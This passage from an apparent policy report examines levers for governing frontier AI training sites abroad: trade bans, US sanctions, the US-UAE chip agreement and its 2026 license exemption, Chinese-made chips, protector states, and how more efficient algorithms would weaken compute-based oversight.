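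No such organization exists for AI. Its members would need to include most large markets, or a country that failed to comply could sell elsewhere. Enforcement would also be difficult, because a customs officer can see where a machine came from but not which model helped design it. Countries might also challenge a trade ban at the World Trade Organization. The threat to withhold chips would be easier to carry out, but it depends on the few countries that make the chips or the machines that produce them.

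### Sanctions

The US Treasury can freeze the American assets of a zone's owners and forbid Americans to do business with them. Foreign banks that need dollars often drop sanctioned clients too. The usual legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which requires the president to declare a national emergency first. Heim and colleagues note that critics could see a permanent emergency over AI as government overreach.

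A frontier site would be more vulnerable to sanctions than most targets because it needs a steady supply of parts, staff and newer chips. But a training run can finish in months, and sanctions imposed afterward would not take the model away from its developer.

American sanctions did not keep scam compounds out of the Golden Triangle zone in Laos, and Laos acted only when China pressed it to. This suggests that pressure works better when it comes from a country the host depends on, although a casino needs much less from American suppliers than a data center does.

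### The bargain with Abu Dhabi

The United States took a different approach with the Emirates, offering chips in return for promises. In May 2025 the two presidents unveiled a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as the largest such project outside the United States and as part of a new technology agreement between the two governments. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the consortium building it with American partners.

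Officials described some of the conditions publicly in 2025, but not in enough detail to show what would count as a violation.

| Subject | What officials have said | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and operation | G42 builds the campus with American partners, and American companies operate the data centers | Who has the final say over each building |
| Customers | Access is for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, with customer checks | How the governments approve providers, and what the checks involve |
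| Security | The Emirates will align its national security rules with American ones and prevent diversion of chips | Any right for American inspectors to enter |
| Investment | The Emirates will fund data centers in the United States at least as large as those at home | A timetable |
| Reporting | G42 must meet security and reporting requirements for chips approved in November 2025 | The requirements themselves |

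These conditions are mainly meant to keep chips and models away from China. None of the published conditions requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities. The Institute for Progress's proposed Special Compute Zones would make a similar trade inside the United States, offering permits instead of chips, and they wouldn't require this testing either.

The US government could check some of the promises by asking suppliers how many chips they delivered and asking American operators for their records. Outsiders can follow the construction by satellite, but they cannot see who uses the chips, and neither government publishes reports on compliance.

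On July 10, 2026, the United States relaxed its terms further by exempting the Emirati government and approved companies from the license requirement for advanced AI chips, as Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The exemption covers G42 and its subsidiary Core42, as well as American companies in the country such as Amazon, Apple and xAI. Most of the companies likely to build a frontier site in the Emirates therefore no longer need a license.

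The Commerce Department justified the change by citing Emirati help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February. According to Freifeld, it also mentioned trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. These are reasons to reward an ally, but they have little to do with how well the Emirates supervises its data centers. License applications also let the United States attach conditions to each large order, an opportunity it has mostly given up for these companies.

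The United States still has some influence. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes Gulf governments as having placed a huge bet on Nvidia, so they will need American approval again for later generations of chips. The United States could withdraw a company's exemption, though it would be reluctant to anger a government whose help it wants against Iran.

The best time to bargain with the Emirates was before the chips arrived. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, counted three large public cloud regions there in October 2023, none of which offered the Nvidia AI chips in the survey. The survey left out private clusters, so the country may have had some of these chips there. The paper argues that the country where chips are located is best placed to regulate their use. The United States is giving the Emirates that advantage by supplying the chips.

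### Chinese-made chips and powerful protectors

A zone that bought its chips from Huawei would avoid American chip licensing, location checks and any conditions attached to American deliveries. There was little sign of this outside China by 2024. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify.

That may change as Chinese production grows. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China has helped Chinese developers in the short term but doesn't appear to have weakened China's effort to make its own chips. A zone as efficient as Huawei's Horinger site would need about 1,700 megawatts, instead of 1,037, to match New Carlisle's computing power. China would also have to supply the zone with chips that its own developers want.

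China could protect a zone in other ways, by lending it money, buying its services or retaliating against governments that imposed sanctions. A small host with that support could ignore most of the pressure described here. It would still lose customers in Europe if it broke European product rules, but a developer training a model for its own use might not care.

The United States could also protect a zone. It has already won its companies an exemption from parts of the global minimum tax. If it wanted an American developer to train in a foreign zone without interference, other governments would lose the help of the country with the most operators, the leading chip designers and control over dollar payments. Europe could still regulate the finished product. The Netherlands could restrict sales of ASML's machines, but doing so would hurt the whole chip industry to influence one site.

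### If models need less computing

All measures that depend on a site's size become weaker if developers learn to build equally capable models with fewer chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, smuggling and gaps in enforcement have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Smaller models are also becoming more valuable for specific uses, even when they were not trained on the best chips.

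If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a training run that needs all of New Carlisle today would need about 26,000 H100-equivalents and 32 megawatts in five years. Many ordinary data centers are that large, so the site would no longer stand out in satellite images, and a host could power it without building a new power station.

The developers with the most computing power would probably still reach new abilities first. Governments that watched the largest sites could therefore learn what a model could do some years before a small zone could train a similar one. They could use that time to prepare defenses or agree on rules with likely hosts. Lowering the legal thresholds would help for a while, but regulators would then have to check many more data centers, most of them doing harmless work.
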